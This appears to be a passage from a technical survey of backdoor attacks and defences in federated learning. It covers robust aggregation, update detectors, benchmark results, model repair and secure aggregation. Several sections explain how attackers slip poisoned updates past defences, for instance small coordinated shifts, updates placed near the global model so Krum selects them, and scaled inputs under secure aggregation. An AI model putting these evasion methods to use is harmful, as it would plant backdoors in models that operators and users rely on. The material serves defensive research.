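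$$A_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m}\sum_{x\in U_j} x$$

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. For the trimmed mean, $\beta$ must be at least the share of malicious clients and less than one half, so the operator has to estimate that share, which the median does not require.

Suppose five clients report their changes to one weight when the model has nearly converged. Four are honest and report −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. The results depend on the fifth client as follows, with the trimmed mean dropping one value at each end:

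| Fifth client's value | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.00 (scaled up) | 0.600 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 0.015 (small) | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The scaled value greatly distorts the mean but moves the median only as far as the next honest value. The small value moves the median by the same amount, which is more than three times as far as it moves the mean. If the attacker sends the small value every round and the honest values stay the same, the weight rises by 0.03 in three rounds under the median, compared with ten under the mean. In practice, honest clients push the weight back if the main task depends on it. With more clients, the honest values also lie closer together, so a single attacker moves the median less.

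A larger minority of malicious clients can reverse the median's direction. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. When two malicious clients report −4 and −2, the median of all five values is −0.1.

Small coordinated shifts work because they stay within the normal variation among honest clients. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack based on this. The malicious clients estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each weight from their own honest training, then submit only values between $\mu_j - z\sigma_j$ and $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$. If 24 of 50 clients are malicious and submit the same value, that value becomes the median once two honest values lie beyond it. Baruch and colleagues expect this to happen for $z$ up to about 1.75.

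The backdoor experiments used a much narrower range, with $z = 0.2$. Twelve of 51 clients were malicious, and all clients had data from the same distribution. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of a pixel-pattern backdoor was 7.3% under plain averaging, 80.7% under a variant of the trimmed mean and 95.1% under Krum. Averaging diluted the shift with 39 honest updates, while the robust rules favoured values near the middle, where the attackers had placed theirs. With a larger shift on MNIST, however, the backdoor's success rate reached 100% under averaging too.

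### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$A = \arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\lVert z-u_i\rVert_2$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is client $i$'s weight, usually its share of the data. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, introduced this rule as RFA. Their algorithm starts from a guess $z$ and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average:

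$$z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \beta_i u_i}{\sum_i \beta_i},\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{\max\left(\nu,\lVert z-u_i\rVert_2\right)}$$

The small constant $\nu$ prevents division by zero. An update a hundred times as far away gets a hundredth of the weight, so an attacker gains almost no extra influence by scaling up its update. Three to five repetitions usually give a good approximation. Because each repetition needs only an average, RFA can work with secure aggregation using about three times as much communication, provided that malicious clients compute their $\beta_i$ honestly.

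The geometric median can tolerate arbitrary updates from clients with up to half of the total weight. Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA with corrupted clients that trained on inverted images or reversed text. RFA was more accurate than FedAvg with a linear model, but the two did about equally well with a convolutional network and an LSTM. When corrupted clients sent updates designed to reverse the average, FedAvg diverged in nearly every test, but RFA still converged. None of these experiments involved a backdoor.

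### Krum and Multi-Krum

A server could also select the one update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding attackers can defeat this rule. One submits an extreme update, which moves the average of all submissions far from the honest ones. The other submits that average, which the server selects because the average always has the smallest total squared distance.

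Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server gives each update the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert_2^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $m-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$. It uses the update with the lowest score as $A$ and discards the rest. The theory requires $m > 2f+2$. With ten clients and one presumed attacker, each score covers seven neighbours.

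Using a single update wastes most of the clients' work, so Multi-Krum averages a set $S$ of $k$ low-scoring updates:

$$A=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}u_i$$

In the original version, the server selects one update, removes it, recalculates the scores and repeats. A faster version calculates the scores once and takes the $k$ updates with the best scores. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this version was robust, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that it is in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

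### FoolsGold and the robust learning rate

FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates resemble one another too closely. If $h_i$ is the sum of client $i$'s updates so far, the basic weight is

$$w_i = 1-\max_{j\neq i}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

Two clients whose updates keep pointing in the same direction get weights near zero. The full method also rescales the weights and adjusts for honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker. It needs honest clients to differ from one another, so it works better when data are unevenly distributed across clients, as Baruch and colleagues point out. But a lone attacker may keep its full weight because it has no accomplice to resemble.

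The robust learning rate (RLR) keeps the average but changes the server learning rate $\eta$ for each weight according to how many clients agree on the direction:

$$\eta_j=\begin{cases}\eta & \text{if }\left|\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{sign}(u_{i,j})\right|\ge\theta\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten clients and $\theta = 6$, an 8–2 split counts as agreement and the server moves the weight in the direction of the average, but a 7–3 split does not, so the server moves the weight in the opposite direction. The defense assumes that a few attackers cannot produce broad agreement on the weights that carry the backdoor, so reversing the step on those weights should undo the attackers' changes.

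### What the guarantees cover

The theorems behind the median, the trimmed mean, RFA and Krum concern whether training still converges to a good model when some clients send arbitrary updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker also wants training to converge, because nobody would use a broken model.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that training with Krum eventually reaches a region where the gradient of the main task is small. A backdoored model can lie in that region, since its behavior on triggered inputs hardly affects its error on ordinary data. The proof also requires the true gradient to be long compared with the noise in honest clients' estimates. With ten clients and one attacker, it must be more than 4.8 times as long as the typical error of one client's estimate. This condition fails near convergence because the gradient shrinks. Blanchard and colleagues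 warn that attackers can then use the noise to bias the server's choice, and backdoors planted at this stage also last longest.

The guarantees of Yin and colleagues limit the error of the learned model. For $m$ clients with $N$ examples each, of which a share $p$ is malicious, the trimmed mean achieves an error of order

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{Nm}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. The median adds a term of order $1/N$. For a strongly convex loss, which has a single best model, no method can do better in terms of $p$, $N$ and $m$. Staying close to the single best model would restrict a backdoor as well, but neural networks have many good models, and some of them may contain one.

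*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of the median and the trimmed mean can be larger than that of the best possible rule by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For the ResNet-18 with 2.7 million parameters in the early backdoor experiments, that factor is about 1,600.

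Bareilles and colleagues measure robustness by how far the combined update can stray from the honest average, relative to how much honest clients differ:

$$\kappa^*=\sup\frac{\lVert A-\bar u_S\rVert_2^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert u_i-\bar u_S\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $S$ is the set of $m-f$ honest clients, $\bar u_S$ is their average update, and the supremum is over every set of updates and every choice of honest clients. With ten clients, one of them an attacker, their formulas put $\kappa^*$ between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it averages nine updates. No rule can have a $\kappa^*$ below 0.125 in this setting.

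To turn these values into distances, suppose honest updates typically lie at a distance of 1 from their average. The guarantee for Multi-Krum then allows an error of up to 1.6, and even an ideal rule would have to allow 0.35. An attacker who finds a backdoored model within the permitted error doesn't violate the guarantee. The permitted error doubles if the honest updates spread out twice as far.

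### Uneven data and lost accuracy

Non-IID data therefore make attacks easier, and they also make models trained with robust rules less accurate when nobody attacks. Suppose only one client in five has pictures of kangaroos, and learning to recognise them requires raising a certain weight. That client reports a change of 0.05 and the others report 0. The mean is 0.01, so the model slowly learns about kangaroos, but the median is 0, so the weight doesn't rise however often the client takes part.

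Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that, even without an attack, replacing the average with a median reduced main-task accuracy in their word-prediction experiment from 19.3% to 16.2%, a loss of about one correct prediction in six.

Robust aggregation can lose very little accuracy when the data are IID, as its theory assumes, and the failure is of the kind it was designed for. Yin and colleagues divided MNIST randomly among 40 machines and reversed the digit labels on 5% of them, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. The accuracy of a simple linear classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

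### How Krum can select the attacker's update

Krum prefers updates with close neighbours, and an attacker can exploit this by submitting a backdoored model very near the current global model. Suppose ten clients take part near convergence, nine honest updates have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, and the malicious update has length 0.1 and is at right angles to all of them. The squared distance between two honest updates is $1+1=2$, while the squared distance from the malicious update to any honest one is $1+0.01=1.01$. With seven neighbours each, the scores are:

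- $7\times1.01=7.07$ for the malicious update
- $1.01+6\times2=13.01$ for each honest update

Krum selects the malicious update by a wide margin, and the attacker has no need to scale it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 participants in one round. Honest updates were widely scattered, and an attacker controlling a tiny fraction of the participants had a high probability of having its update selected. The attacker can submit the same model from every client it controls, which gives each copy some neighbours at distance zero. They consider Multi-Krum similarly vulnerable, although there the attacker once again has to scale its update, while keeping it close to the global model.

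Bhagoji and colleagues ran their alternating minimisation attack against Krum with ten clients, one of them malicious. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker boosted its update by a factor of only 2, compared with 10 under averaging, and the global model still performed well on the main task. *Fall of Empires* proves that attackers who know the honest updates can also defeat Krum under certain conditions. They all submit the honest average multiplied by a small negative number, and Krum selects it, which moves training slightly backwards.

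### Results in the BackFed benchmark

In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues compared these rules using fixed pixel patterns as triggers. Only the single-shot attack scales its updates, and all its malicious clients send them in the same round. The first four columns give attack success rates, and the last gives main-task accuracy when the rule is used from the start of training with no attacker.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, repeated | CIFAR-10, single-shot | Characters, repeated | Characters, single-shot | Accuracy without attack |
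| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 99.4% | 65.2% | 87.6% | 74.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 0.7% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 85.6% | 0.5% | 70.8% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 23.3% | 99.4% | 0.5% | 68.9% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 68.2% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 10.2% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 27.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean stopped the single-shot attack but failed against the repeated one, while Krum did the reverse. The single-shot attack scales up the malicious update, which makes it extreme in most weights, so the trimmed mean discards nearly all of it. In the repeated attack, the malicious values mostly lie within the honest range and are not trimmed. They also get slightly more weight than under FedAvg. If the server drops one of ten values at each end, each remaining value has a weight of 1/8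 instead of 1/10. This may partly explain why the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging.

Krum usually rejected the poisoned updates in the repeated attack, where the attackers supplied only about one update in ten. But those attackers had not tried to keep their updates close to the global model, so the 5.1% is weak evidence of how Krum would perform against an attacker who knows that the server uses it. Edge-case poisoning evaded Krum on handwritten characters even without keeping its updates close to the global model.

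Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's failure in the single-shot attack to the scaled updates being close to one another, though far from the honest ones. This can happen only if the attackers have enough clients in the round. With ten clients and $f = 1$, a distant cluster needs eight members for each to have seven close neighbours, and under Krum's condition $m>2f+2$ such a cluster must always be a majority. Dao and colleagues do not state how many of the ten clients were attackers. A majority should also have defeated the trimmed mean, so the two CIFAR-10 results are hard to reconcile unless the benchmark's version of Krum counted fewer neighbours than the condition allows. On handwritten characters, Krum stopped the single-shot attack.

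RLR has the lowest backdoor success rates overall, but its 11.3% on CIFAR-10 is misleading because it is an average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The success rate peaked at 100% and was still above 50% as late as 97 rounds after the attack. When Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch with RLR, it reached only 27.9% accuracy, probably because clients with uneven data disagree about many weights and the server keeps reversing useful steps. FoolsGold's 10.2% is so low that its implementation or settings may have been at fault.

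The paper lists the accuracy figures under handwritten characters, but they look more like CIFAR-10 results. The CIFAR-10 model had 74.0% accuracy before the attacks, close to the 74.8% for FedAvg, and 10.2% is about what random guessing would give with ten classes. Whichever data set the figures come from, the median lowered accuracy by 20.7 points, far more than in the word-prediction test.

Attacks with optimised triggers also succeeded against most of these rules. On CIFAR-10, A3FL's attack success rate was at least 98.9% under the median, the trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold, 64.5% under RLR and 31.9% under Krum.

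The server's settings affect all these results. Dao and colleagues set the server learning rate to 0.1 for every rule that uses one. At that rate, if Krum selects a malicious update, the global model moves only a tenth of the way to the attacker's model, whereas at a rate of 1 the attacker's model would replace it in a single round. For CIFAR-10, they also started from a model trained with FedAvg and trained it under each rule for 300 rounds before attacking it. The trimmed share, Krum's $f$ and RLR's threshold $\theta$ matter too, and an operator would have to choose them without knowing how many clients are malicious.

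## Detecting malicious updates and repairing the model

Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of outliers, usually without identifying dishonest clients. A detector classifies each update as honest or malicious, and the server averages only the updates that pass. Honest updates keep their full effect if the detector works, but rejecting them by mistake gives any remaining malicious updates more weight in the average.

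### Comparing the directions of updates

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine a filter with clipping and noise. An attacker who trains hard on the backdoor changes the direction of its update, which the filter may catch. An attacker who scales up its update runs into the clipping bound. Weaker poisoning may pass both, but noise can erase its smaller effect. In each round, the server does the following:

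1. It calculates the cosine distance between every pair of submissions, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.
2. It uses a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, to find a dense group containing more than half of the clients, and rejects everything outside it.
3. It clips the accepted updates to the median length $S$ of all updates, including rejected ones.
4. It averages the accepted updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight of the new global model.

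The server needs no data of its own, but it needs access to individual updates, and more than half of the clients must be honest. The paper describes the distances as angles between updates, which scaling does not affect, but its formula compares whole local models. Scaling an update changes the direction of the resulting model.

The noise level comes from differential privacy:

$$\sigma=\lambda S,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

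Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues argue for FLAME on the grounds that a model with enough differential privacy is free of backdoors. But with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise multiplier $\lambda$ is 4.8, so the noise on each weight would be nearly five times the length of a whole clipped update. In a network with 2.7 million parameters, keeping the total noise to about one update length would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 8,000. An $\varepsilon$ that large gives no meaningful guarantee, so the case for FLAME rests on experiments.

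In the original tests, FLAME cut the success rate of constrain-and-scale from 81.9% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 0% on Reddit, with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. It cut the success of edge-case attacks from 42.8% to 4.0%, but accuracy was 5 points lower than without a defence.

In a further test, attackers tried to evade the filter. They controlled 80 of 200 clients and poisoned a different share of each one's data, between 5% and 20%, so that no clear gap separated malicious models from honest ones. Honest clients made up 60% of the total but supplied only about a third of the updates that passed the filter. With the filter alone, the backdoor worked every time. Adding clipping and noise reduced its success rate to 0%.

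AlignIns, a detector from 2025, checks the overall direction of each update and also compares the signs of the update's largest changes with the signs that most clients report.

### Comparing updates with clean data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean data set, of about 100 examples. The server trains the global model on this data in every round, which produces an update $u_0$ that it can trust. Each client's weight depends on how closely its update agrees with $u_0$:

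$$A=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\max\left(0,\cos(u_i,u_0)\right)$$

The formula also rescales every update to the length of $u_0$. If three clients have cosines of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5, they receive two thirds, one third and none of the total weight, and the last client gains nothing by scaling up its update. But a backdoored update does not necessarily point away from $u_0$. An attacker who trains mostly on ordinary images could have the cosine of 0.4 and receive a third of the total weight.

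Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust had an error rate of 4% on MNIST under every attack they tried, the same as FedAvg without an attack. This held even when 60% of the clients used an attack optimised against FLTrust, but that attack aimed to make the model inaccurate rather than to plant a backdoor. Their theorem allows any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that the server's clean data comes from the same distribution as every client's data.

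Dao and colleagues object that holding clean data on the server contradicts the privacy purpose of federated learning. That objection is weak if the operator collects the data itself, as Google did by having employees type on Gboard. A harder problem is making 100 examples represent clients whose data differ widely.

### Inspecting what an update has learned

A classifier's output layer has separate weights for each class. If a client trains heavily on images labelled "bird", the weights for "bird" will change more than the others. Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, use such traces to infer what kind of data a client trained on, without seeing the data:

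1. From the changes in the output layer, the server estimates how varied each client's data were and labels updates from very uniform data as suspicious.
2. It groups clients whose data appear similar, judging by the output layer and the models' predictions, among other signals.
3. It rejects a group if enough of its members are suspicious, and clips the remaining updates.

Voting within groups can keep an honest client's unusual update from being rejected if similar clients look normal. Like FLAME, DeepSight needs access to individual updates and an honest majority, and it relies on clipping to weaken any poisoning too faint for the filter to detect.

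*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) relies on the observation that a new backdoor tends to preserve an older one with the same target label. Before sending out the global model, the server trains it to give chosen labels to out-of-distribution images, which belong to none of the model's classes. Honest training should erase these associations. If a returned model still labels many of the images "bird", for example, the server concludes that the client has planted a backdoor with that target label. The server must hold suitable images and test every returned model, but it needs no data from the main task.

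*BackdoorIndicator* reports that it consistently outperforms other defences. *Coward* (2025), which proposes a competing method, points out that BackdoorIndicator has a weakness because neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to an arbitrary class with high confidence. An honest client whose photographs are mostly of birds may well return a model that classifies almost any unfamiliar image as a bird.

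FLDetector uses a client's history. Ye and colleagues give the underlying approximation as

$$\hat u_i^{\,t}=u_i^{\,t-1}+\hat H\left(G^t-G^{t-1}\right)$$

where $\hat H$ is an estimate, from past global models, of how updates respond to changes in the model. The server rejects clients whose actual updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. It needs several rounds of records before it can start, and it needs clients that return, so the method does not suit phones that take part only once.

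### Asking other clients to check

Several defences have clients evaluate the model, because clients hold real data that the server lacks. In BaFFLe, clients test the new global model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. The server doesn't need individual updates for this, but the clients have no triggered inputs, so they can notice a backdoor only if it also changes how the model behaves on ordinary inputs.

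CrowdGuard and FLShield send each client's local model to other clients for evaluation. CrowdGuard compares the local model's activations throughout the network with those of the global model, while FLShield measures how much the loss changes for each class. Both methods reveal clients' models to other participants, which adds a privacy risk, and some of the evaluating clients may be malicious.

### Detection results under common conditions

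Dao and colleagues tested six detectors in their benchmark, including Multi-Krum and RFLBAT, which clusters simplified versions of the updates. They gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round. In the following CIFAR-10 results, the first two columns give the share of malicious updates that each detector found and the share of its rejections that were correct, both for the fixed pixel pattern. The next three give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of honest updates rejected in rounds without an attacker.

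| Detector | Found | Correct rejections | Fixed pattern | Edge cases | A3FL | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (FedAvg) | – | – | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | – |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 68.2% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 25.6% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 26.3% | 39.0% | 46.9% | 93.8% | 7.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
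| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 81.6% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 99.1% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 40.0% | 51.9% | 41.9% | 93.5% | 5% |

IBA reached 100% against all six, which is less surprising given that its triggers can fool a model without a backdoor.

FLAME did worse than chance at detecting malicious updates. In rounds with an attacker, about 15% of the updates were malicious on average, but only 4.1% of those FLAME rejected were. With ten clients per round, FLAME can reject at most four updates, and its false-alarm rate suggests that it nearly always rejected four. The poisoned updates were usually in the majority cluster, and removing four honest updates raised the weight of a malicious one from a tenth to a sixth. This probably explains why the backdoor worked better with FLAME than with plain averaging.

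BackdoorIndicator had the opposite problem and rejected almost all updates. Its figures for the fixed pattern imply that it removed about nine in ten updates and that most of those it accepted were malicious. A3FL's low success rate therefore doesn't show that BackdoorIndicator detected the attack accurately, since very few updates of any kind reached the model. Main-task accuracy was 61.3%, compared with at least 70.7% under the other detectors.

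The benchmark's text does not always match its table. According to the text, A3FL and IBA kept success rates of 60% to 100% even against BackdoorIndicator, but the table gives 17.2% for A3FL. The text also states that Multi-Krum kept the success rate for edge cases below 20%, while the table gives 35.4%. Finally, the text suggests that optimised triggers made detection nearly random for every method, but Multi-Krum found 84.5% of the malicious updates in the A3FL attack, slightly more than for the fixed pattern.

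Multi-Krum's lead depends on being given the number of malicious updates, which a real server would not have. Even with that number, it found only 26.3% of malicious updates in the fixed-pattern attack on handwritten characters and 2.1% in the edge-case attack. DeepSight, one of the weakest detectors on CIFAR-10, found 93.7% and 56.7% in the same two attacks. In the fixed-pattern attack, 58.1% of the updates DeepSight rejected were malicious, compared with about a tenth of all updates. An operator could not have predicted from one data set which detector would work on the other.

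The attackers in these tests did not adjust their updates to the defence, but an attacker who knows the detector can adapt to it.

### Why honest outliers look malicious

Ye and colleagues examined how far detectors can rely on honest updates being close together. They tested nine detectors against DBA with different kinds of uneven data. The server sampled 25 of 100 clients per round, and the 30% of clients that were malicious each poisoned a fifth of their data. A defence counted as successful if it kept the backdoor's success rate below 20% and reduced main-task accuracy by no more than 3 points. Success generally required detecting more than 95% of the malicious updates.

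Differences between clients' labels caused the most trouble for detection. An honest client with mostly cat pictures returns a model that predicts "cat" too often. A backdoored model can similarly predict its target label too often, so another client that tests the two models finds similar errors in both. Uneven labels also make attackers' updates less alike, because each attacker combines the backdoor with different ordinary data. This defeats FoolsGold, which detects attackers by the similarity of their updates.

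Differences in how much data clients have also affect detection. A small data set can make an honest client's model look unusual, and a malicious client with few examples may change its model so little that the backdoor is hard to detect. Adding different levels of noise to the clients' images had little effect on detection.

On CIFAR-10, FLAME and FLDetector succeeded in most settings, as did FreqFed, which compares updates after a frequency transformation. All three failed when the Dirichlet parameter was 0.1, with backdoor success rates of 91.9% for FLAME, 96.3% for FLDetector and 93.5% for FreqFed. FLShield also failed there but did well when clients' data differed less. Nearly every defence failed on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but many more images and greater variety.

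With FLTrust, the backdoor's success rate exceeded 92% in most of the settings with uneven data across clients, and the defense typically detected between 45% and 55% of malicious updates. FLTrust rejects any update whose direction is more than 90 degrees from that of the server's own update. A random direction has a 50% chance of being rejected, so the comparison may have given the server almost no information about which clients were malicious.

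In the most extreme test, each honest client had images of only one class, and the attackers used mislabelled edge cases. An attacker that labels all its aeroplane images as trucks behaves much like an honest client that has only truck images. FLDetector and FLShield even rated malicious clients as more normal than honest ones, because the global model had learned more from the attackers' consistent data. Only FoolsGold succeeded, because the attackers all used the same kind of images, but they could easily have disguised that similarity with noise.

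Heavier poisoning was easier to detect. When each client had data from two classes, FLAME failed against attackers who made one pass over their data but succeeded against those who made three or more. An attacker who plants the backdoor gradually therefore has an advantage over one who tries to plant it quickly.

Ye and colleagues recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield where data differ only mildly between clients. In their tests, FLAME worked with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, but it failed at the same value in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. Lian and colleagues also had better results with FLAME than Dao and colleagues did. The studies differ in the share of attackers, the number of clients per round and the amount of local training, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

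Detection results depend partly on the attack used in the test. Ye and colleagues used DBA, which splits a trigger among malicious clients, for their main tests because they considered it the simplest case and reasoned that a detector that missed it would also miss stronger attacks. But split triggers seem to be easier to detect than whole ones. In the benchmark, FLAME found 35.6% of malicious updates from DBA, three times its rate for the fixed pattern. Success against DBA is therefore weak evidence that a detector would stop an attack that uses an ordinary patch as its trigger.

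In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) combine a search for unusual updates with a reputation for each client. In their own simulations on traffic signs, attacks succeeded 1.1% to 11% of the time against this method, compared with 23% to 76% against two other defences.

One detection method projects the updates onto a line chosen to maximise kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. In a demonstration with ten malicious clients out of 30, the projection separated the two groups clearly. But maximising kurtosis should not favour such a projection, because two tight groups of 10 and 20 have a kurtosis of 1.5, half that of a normal distribution. The value would exceed the normal one only if attackers made up less than about 21% of clients. The method needs independent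 testing with fewer attackers and more varied data.

### Repairing an infected model

If the detector misses a backdoor, the operator can try to remove it from the global model. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger (trigger inversion), then trains the model to ignore it, but the method needs clean data on the server.

FLIP runs the defence on the clients, so the server needs no data. As Dao and colleagues describe it, each participating client reconstructs possible triggers, adds them to its own images and trains on the altered images. If the images keep their correct labels, the model learns to ignore the patterns. This could also help against A3FL and IBA, because it hardens the model against misleading patterns whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. But the search takes computing time on every device, malicious clients can skip it, and searching for patches is poorly suited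 to semantic and edge-case backdoors, which may have no patch to find.

Pruning removes neurons that ordinary inputs seldom activate, because a backdoor may depend on them. In a federated version that Wehbi and colleagues summarise, clients measure how active each neuron is on their own data and send the server a suggested pruning order. The server combines these lists and prunes the least-used neurons without seeing the clients' data. However, malicious clients could submit lists that protect the neurons their backdoor needs. Pruning can also fail without such interference, as it did in the repair tests by Lian and colleagues.

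Ye and colleagues suggest that clients could instead personalise the global model by adapting it to their own data, which may gradually erase the backdoor from each client's copy. However, the PFedBA attack targets personalised models, so this repair is not dependable either.

FedRecover repairs a model when the operator discovers the malicious clients only after training. The server keeps past global models and every client's updates, then repeats the training without the malicious clients. To spare the honest clients most of the work, the server estimates their updates on the corrected models with an approximation like FLDetector's. The honest clients still compute exact updates in some rounds to keep the estimates from drifting.

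Storing the updates alone would take about 216 gigabytes for a network with 2.7 million parameters trained for 2,000 rounds with ten clients per round, at four bytes per parameter. Recovery also depends on knowing which clients to exclude. If the server relied on a detector that had found 11.5% of the malicious updates, as FLAME did in the benchmark, retraining could include most of the malicious updates again.

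## Secure aggregation and the loss of per-client inspection

Most of the detectors and robust rules described so far need access to individual updates, but some federated systems hide them because an update reveals something about the client's training data. For example, when a client trains a next-word predictor, only the embeddings of words in its own text change. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, warn that someone who inspects a user's latest update can sometimes learn individual words the user has typed. Their protocol, developed at Google, lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. The server might still learn that someone in the round typed a certain word, but it can't tell which user did.

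### How the masks cancel

Each client first converts its update into whole numbers between 0 and $R-1$. All arithmetic is modulo $R$, so with $R = 1{,}000$, adding 2 to 999 gives 1. Every pair of clients $u<v$ then agrees on a random mask $s_{u,v}$, which client $u$ adds to its update and client $v$ subtracts. Client $u$ therefore sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

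where $x_u$ is its real update. Each mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel when the server adds up the messages.

Suppose three clients each report a change to the same weight, to the nearest hundredth. Clients A and C are honest and report 0.02 and 0.01. Client B is an attacker that has scaled its change up to 3.00.

| Client | Real value | Masks | Message to the server |
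| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | +417 +850 | 269 |
| B | 300 | −417 +263 | 146 |
| C | 1 | −850 −263 | 888 |

The messages add up to 1,303, which is 303 modulo 1,000, the correct total. The server can tell that 303 is far too high, but not which client is responsible. If the mask between B and C had been 562 instead of 263, B reporting 1 and C reporting 300 would have produced exactly the same messages. The server doesn't know the mask, and every possible value of it is equally likely. The messages are also consistent with each of the three clients reporting 101.

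A real update has many thousands of weights, and sending a separate mask of that length to every other client would use too much bandwidth. Instead, each pair of clients uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement to agree on a short random seed, which both expand into the same long mask. The server relays the public keys because phones usually can't contact each other directly.

The protocol must also handle clients that drop out. If C goes offline before sending its message, the other two messages add up to 415, which still contains the masks 850 and 263. Removing these masks gives 302, the sum for A and B, but the server needs C's secret key to recalculate them. Each client therefore splits its key into shares at the start and gives one to every other client. With Shamir's secret sharing, any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild the key, while fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it. An earlier version,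 in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), had clients share the masks themselves.

Rebuilding C's key can expose its update if C was only slow and its message arrives after the server has recalculated C's masks. A dishonest server could also read the update by falsely reporting that C had dropped out. To prevent this, every client adds a second mask, generated from a private seed that it also splits into shares. The server asks the other clients for shares of a client's key if that client has dropped out, or for shares of its private seed if its message has arrived. An honest client never reveals both kinds of share for the same client. If the server may cheat, the clients also sign the list of those still present, so that the server can't give them different lists.

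To protect against a dishonest server acting alone, $t$ must be more than half the number of clients. If up to a third of the clients might collude with the server, $t$ must be more than two thirds of the number of clients. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values, the protocol used 1.73 times the traffic of unprotected updates. Dropouts mainly increase the server's computation time. With 500 clients and 100,000 weights, it rose from 2 seconds when everyone stayed to 143 seconds when 30% dropped out.

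### What the server can no longer check

Under plain FedAvg, a backdoor attack has the same effect with or without secure aggregation, because the server obtains the same sum it would have calculated from visible updates. But the operator loses defences that depend on information the server can't calculate from masked updates. Clipping requires the length of each update, a median requires sorted values for each weight, and Krum requires the distances between updates. As *SAFELearning* (2021) points out, the attacker can then submit any parameters it likes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure aggregation makes their attack easier because the server can neither detect abnormal updates nor trace them to a participant.

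The effect of secure aggregation on a backdoor attack depends on which defence the operator gives up. Losing norm clipping matters a great deal when an attacker sends a single scaled update. Losing FLAME would have helped the operator in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, where a fixed-pattern backdoor was more successful with the filter than under plain averaging.

The basic protocol also allows model replacement. If $n$ clients may each report values up to $M$, then $R$ must be larger than $nM$ to hold their sum. A malicious client can therefore submit a value $n$ times the honest maximum, which is the factor it needs to replace the model in a plain average of $n$ updates. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check that inputs are within bounds. They suggest that the server could discard an obviously malformed sum and repeat the round with other clients, but a client that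 only doubled its values would be hard to notice.

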